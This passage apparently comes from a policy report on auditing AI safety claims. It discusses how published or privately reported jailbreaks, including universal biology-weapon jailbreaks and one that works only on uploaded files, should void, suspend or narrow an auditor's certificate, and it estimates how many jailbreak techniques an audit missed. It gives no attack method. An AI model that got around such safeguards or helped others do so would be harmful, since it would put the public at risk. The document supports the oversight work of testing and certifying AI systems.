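The government has powers and secret information that a clearinghouse would lack. Foreign researchers would find a clearinghouse easier to trust, and its statistics would be more useful to buyers, but dependence on developers' money could compromise it, as it does an auditor. The clearinghouse could handle most reports and pass the most dangerous to the government. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities made a small start by releasing FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI flaws into CERT/CC's existing process.

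CNAS also proposes monthly meetings between the two agencies and the developers to track whether attackers or defenders are ahead. Recent events support this. By January 2026 Anthropic had reported that more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, with 198,000 attempts, found no universal jailbreak of its new defences. In February AISI published its automated attack, so the claims about the defended products had to be reassessed even though nobody had changed the products.

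### Voiding or narrowing a certificate

The severity score is a poor guide to whether a certificate should remain valid, because it measures how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, not whether the certified claim is still supported. If an auditor had certified that Fable 5 will not write exploits, Amazon's one demonstration would refute that claim, even at CJS-0. The same demonstration would not refute a claim that Fable 5 gives attackers nothing they could not get from weaker models, provided that Anthropic's comparison is right.

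The auditor's hypothetical opinion on Assistant 4.2 covered amateurs with a biology degree, 40 hours and an ordinary account. The auditor could receive several findings after release.

| Finding | Effect on the opinion |
|---|---|
| Somebody publishes a universal biology jailbreak that an ordinary user can follow | Void |
| The developer hid a universal jailbreak from the auditor | Void, since its other evidence is now doubtful |
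| A biology graduate with no jailbreaking experience reports a universal jailbreak in private | Suspended until the auditor has investigated |
| A universal biology jailbreak works only in conversations with uploaded files | Narrowed to exclude uploads, if the developer switches them off |
| Professionals find a universal biology jailbreak in 15 hours and report it in private | Stands, with an updated warning about professionals |
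| A jailbreak works only on malware requests | Stands, after a check that it fails on biology |

The graduate's report is the hardest case. The claim was that fewer than one in seven such people would succeed, so a single success does not contradict it. But if she had been the twenty-first tester, the upper bound on the success rate would have risen from 14% to about 21%, and the auditor could not have signed. Unlike in the test, nobody knows how many others tried and gave up. The auditor should therefore suspend the opinion and run a new test, which would need 32 people to support the same claim if one of them succeeds.

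Narrowing a safety claim only works if attackers can't get around the new limit. If a jailbreak works only in one language, the auditor can't exclude that language from the claim, because attackers will use it. The auditor can exclude uploaded files, because the developer can switch uploads off. The auditor can also reasonably exclude one product or one group of vetted users, if the developer keeps the rest separate. If the developer can't enforce the limit, the auditor should void the certificate, even if a narrower claim would still be true.

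Repairing the fault doesn't by itself justify restoring the old claim, although developers will want it back. The auditor never had direct evidence that no easy jailbreak existed. The claim was based on a search that found none, and the new jailbreak is evidence that the search missed things, which the repair doesn't change.

A method biologists use to count fish can roughly estimate how many jailbreak techniques an audit missed. Suppose an audit found ten techniques, outsiders later reported six, and two of the six were among the ten. The audit had found a third of what the outsiders found, so if it found a third of all techniques, about 30 exist. Fourteen are known, so about 16 are still undiscovered. The true number is probably higher, because both groups find the easiest techniques.

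The repair also changes the product. A new classifier may interact badly with an old one, and it blocks a different set of harmless requests. The earlier results describe a system that customers no longer use. If the jailbreak that ended the opinion on Assistant 4.2 became public in January, the auditor's page might read:

> Assistant 4.2: opinion withdrawn, 14 January 2027
>
> On 11 January a website published a universal jailbreak for questions about making biological weapons, with instructions an ordinary user could follow. The developer disabled the affected function the same day and installed a repair on 13 January. The published technique failed in all 300 of our attempts against the repaired system. Two of the 40 variations we wrote still worked, and the developer is working to block them. We give no opinion on how long an amateur would need to find another technique.

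To get the original claim back, the developer would have to pay for twenty new testers and a new set of sealed questions.
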